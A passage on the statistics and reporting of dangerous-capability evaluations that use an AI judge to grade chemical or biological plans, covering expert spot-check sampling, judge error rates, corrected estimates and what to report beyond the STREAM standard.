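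The results are still imprecise. For the original generator, the 95% interval for the accepted plans corresponds to between 5% and 17% of all 200 plans, and undetected sound plans among the rejected ones could add as much as 5.5 points. Sixty checks are enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 70% rate, but not from a 15% rate.

For the original generator, this split is about as precise as checking 76 plans drawn at random. For the generator with subtler errors, it is only as precise as checking about 51, so choosing all 60 at random would be better. It makes sense to have the experts read perhaps 20 plans first, estimate the error rates from those, and then decide how to divide the remaining checks.

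The assessor can also sample more heavily from rejected plans that take unusual approaches, because dangerous false alarms are most likely among them. These plans then need to form a separate group with its own weight, since mixing them with the other rejected plans would make the estimate too high.

### What to report

The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues has 28 criteria for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a model graded the answers, developers should identify that model and any changes made to it. They should also describe the rubric and instructions, give an example prompt, and state how many times the judge graded each answer and how they combined the scores. The report should include whether anyone compared the judge with human experts or another automated grader, and how closely the grades agreed.

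In one of the standard's model answers, three experts grade a random 10% of the responses (192 of 1,920), and their scores correlate at about 0.8 with the judge's. The sample covers both high and low scores, but a correlation doesn't give the judge's catch rate or false alarm rate, so a reader could not use it to correct the result.

STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting. A developer who did not check the judge at all can get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why. An assessor who uses a judge for plans that fail after one critical error should therefore report more than the standard requires:

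- the number of plans, the number that the judge accepted, and the exact version of the judge
- how many accepted and how many rejected plans the experts checked, how the assessor chose them, and how many in each group worked
- the catch rate and the false alarm rate on this generator's plans, each with its interval, next to the rates for the previous generator
- the raw accepted share and the corrected estimate, with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge
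- any valid approaches that the judge rejected, described in general terms if the details are hazardous

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they set those thresholds before the test. To rule a capability in, the assessor has to show that enough of the plans the judge accepted really work. Ruling it out depends on the rejected plans, because the upper end of the interval has to be below the threshold even after allowing for sound plans the judge may have rejected.

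If some of this information is too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows a developer to give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.
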